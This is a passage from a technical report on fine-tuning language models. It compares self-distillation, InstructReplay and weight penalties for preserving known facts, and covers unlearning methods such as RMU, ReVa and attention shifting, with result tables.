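The task loss is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities q differ from the teacher's probabilities p, and is zero when they are equal. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ divides the models' scores before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 gives the most likely tokens more weight. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

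The teacher doesn't know the new facts, so the penalty might seem to prevent the student from learning them. A simple case shows why it need not. If λ and τ are both 1 and the answer is a single token, the total loss is lowest when

q(y) = (1 + p(y)) / 2 for the correct answer, and p(y) / 2 for any other

Suppose the training data places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece, but the teacher gives Greece a probability of 2% and Italy 60%. The student's best compromise is to give Greece 51% and Italy 30%. It now answers "Greece", while the probabilities of the other countries keep the same ratios to one another. With Kaplan and colleagues' settings, the correct answer also gets at least half of the probability.

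The table compares self-distillation with methods that limit changes to the weights, each at its best setting. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. The "pull towards earlier weights" penalises distance from a saved copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same, but most strongly protects the weights that matter most for known facts.

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
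|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Pull towards earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Held-out accuracy fell about 15 points from its 93% peak, but self-distillation reduced that drop to 2 points while lowering the share of new facts learned by about 1 point. The other methods recovered at most 5 points. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that interference changes the scores of competing answers, and that self-distillation limits those changes directly while a penalty on weight changes does not.

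In the two larger models, self-distillation kept held-out accuracy at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning. It helped even more with facts that the models knew less firmly. In the small model, accuracy on these facts fell from about 64% to 58% with self-distillation, compared with 43% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The method needs some tuning. A penalty of λ = 1.5 protected old facts better but slowed learning considerably, and a teacher frozen before any fine-tuning gave poor results. Running the teacher alongside the student also takes extra memory and time.

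These results all concern facts that the models could already answer correctly at least some of the time. The training data still gave a definite answer to every question, so self-distillation may not stop a model from guessing when it never learned the answer. A developer could address this by adding "I don't know" examples, or by using steering during training to target the tendency to make things up.

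### What the penalty protects

The penalty directly affects only the text it is computed on. Kaplan and colleagues computed it on training data in which half the facts were already known, so it covered many questions like the held-out ones. Shi and colleagues tested a similar penalty on biomedical and engineering data chosen to teach new facts. They used three models with about 3 to 4 billion weights and measured general abilities such as following instructions, mathematics and programming.

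| Method | Gain on questions about the new facts | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
| LoRA | 5.1 points | 13.7 points |
| Penalty on the new answers | 14.0 points | 20.6 points |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

InstructReplay instead applies the penalty to the original model's answers to 9,600 general instructions, which are generated before fine-tuning. The penalty keeps the model being trained close to the original model's probabilities on those answers while it learns the new facts. This doubles the number of examples in each update, but it prevented most of the loss. Much of that loss came from a change of format, so the table doesn't show whether InstructReplay also reduces false answers to factual questions.

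LoRA did less damage in this experiment, but it also learned much less. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, LoRA learned as many new facts as ordinary fine-tuning but protected the old ones only slightly. Choosing an adapter to save memory may therefore do little to preserve facts.

The wording of new facts also affects how much a model forgets. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that teaching later facts through varied examples preserved substantially more earlier knowledge, and that distillation on text generated by the student model itself also helped. *MixSD* (2026) describes a way to make the training text closer to what the model would have written, on the theory that forcing a model to imitate text it finds improbable causes much of the forgetting.

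### A test on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation and attention-only training on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, using 15,000 Alpaca examples. A larger model judged how often each version's replies to 200 instructions were better than reference replies. The peak in the table, 86.9%, is the highest factual accuracy in any run. The last column compares each run with its own starting point.

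| Method | Replies preferred | Final factual accuracy | Change from peak | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8% | 82.0% | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

Both remedies left the model better at factual questions than before fine-tuning. The test had only 229 factual questions, so the final gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is 13 answers. The questions also came from facts in Alpaca examples, some of which the model may have been trained on. Differences of a point or two in preferred replies are within the normal variation between runs.

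Early stopping would have been difficult to use here because the fully trained models gave their best replies after the fourth epoch, while factual accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning peaked after the third and had dropped to 80.3% by the fourth. A developer who chose when to stop by the quality of the replies would not have noticed most of the loss in accuracy.

### Teaching an unlearned model to refuse

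When the aim is to remove facts, the remedy has to stop the model from filling the gap with inventions. Gu and colleagues designed ReVa for models that have already gone through RMU, the method that scrambles the activations for forget-set text. They took 20 prompts that the RMU model refused and extracted the direction in its activations that goes with refusing. ReVa then trains the model to produce that direction, r, instead of a random one:

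ReVa loss = average over tokens of ‖h(forget text) − c·r‖²

As in RMU, h is the activation at a chosen layer and c sets the size of the target. The table gives the results for Zephyr 7B on questions about hazardous biology, with the same "Are you really sure" follow-up as before.

| Method | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
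| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa produced about as many initial refusals as refusal training did, but far more of ReVa's lasted. Training took 6 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP, the refusal method with answer preservation. The model also became more consistent on common-sense questions and harder to mislead with bad examples, but neither test would show whether it had also started refusing harmless biology questions.

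The model still gave a reply other than a refusal to over a third of the questions, and Gu and colleagues did not measure how many of those replies were false. On multiple-choice questions, the RMU model with ReVa chose "I don't know" only 7.2% of the time, slightly less often than with RMU alone. ReVa may also leave the facts in the model, since Deeb and Roger recovered most facts after RMU by retraining. Gu and colleagues tested ReVa on a single benchmark and didn't examine retraining in any depth.

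### Shifting attention away from facts

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* describes a method called attention shifting, which reduces the model's attention to the words that carry a fact. To find those words, the method hides each one in turn and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. It then sets a target in which their attention is lower and the remaining words share the difference:

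new attention to a word = a × (1 − λ × I) / sum of the same product over all words

Here a is the original attention, I is 1 for a word that carries a fact and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the reduction. If "hairdresser" had 60% of the attention and λ is 0.9, its new share is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. Training adjusts a small adapter so that attention matches these targets on the forget set and increases for important words on the retain set.

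The researchers used this method to make Llama 2 7B forget five of TOFU's invented authors. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on other invented authors and fell from 83% to 80% on general knowledge. Plain gradient ascent lowered the same two scores to 23% and 32%. GPT-4, as judge, found no false answers about the forgotten authors and no trace of the true answers. When the researchers reworded the questions or added noise, 5–7% of the answers were false.

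Despite those low rates, the model didn't always abstain clearly. It answered "Nobody knows" when asked where one author was born, but its reply about another author's birth date ended in garbled text. The method also scored 0.17 on a measure of similarity to a model never trained on the authors, compared with 0.89 for the best alternative. This low score is less of a problem than it looks, because such a model tends to invent facts about the authors.

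Attention shifting hides facts rather than erasing them, and the researchers warn that further fine-tuning could bring them back. It also worked less well on messy web text. The tests of false answers involved authors whom the model had learned about in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are easier to remove than those from pre-training. ReVa was tested on harder material, but the attention-shifting tests measured false answers more directly. The two methods were tested on different models and questions, so the results can't show which is better.

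Making the invented facts consistent is a weaker remedy for counterfactual tuning. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, it improved forgetting but left most of the damage to other knowledge, and the passages take extra work to write and check. The model still learns to state falsehoods. Ye and colleagues argue that excessive refusals are easier to repair, because some further training on unrelated knowledge can partly correct them, whereas restoring truthfulness usually takes much more post-training.
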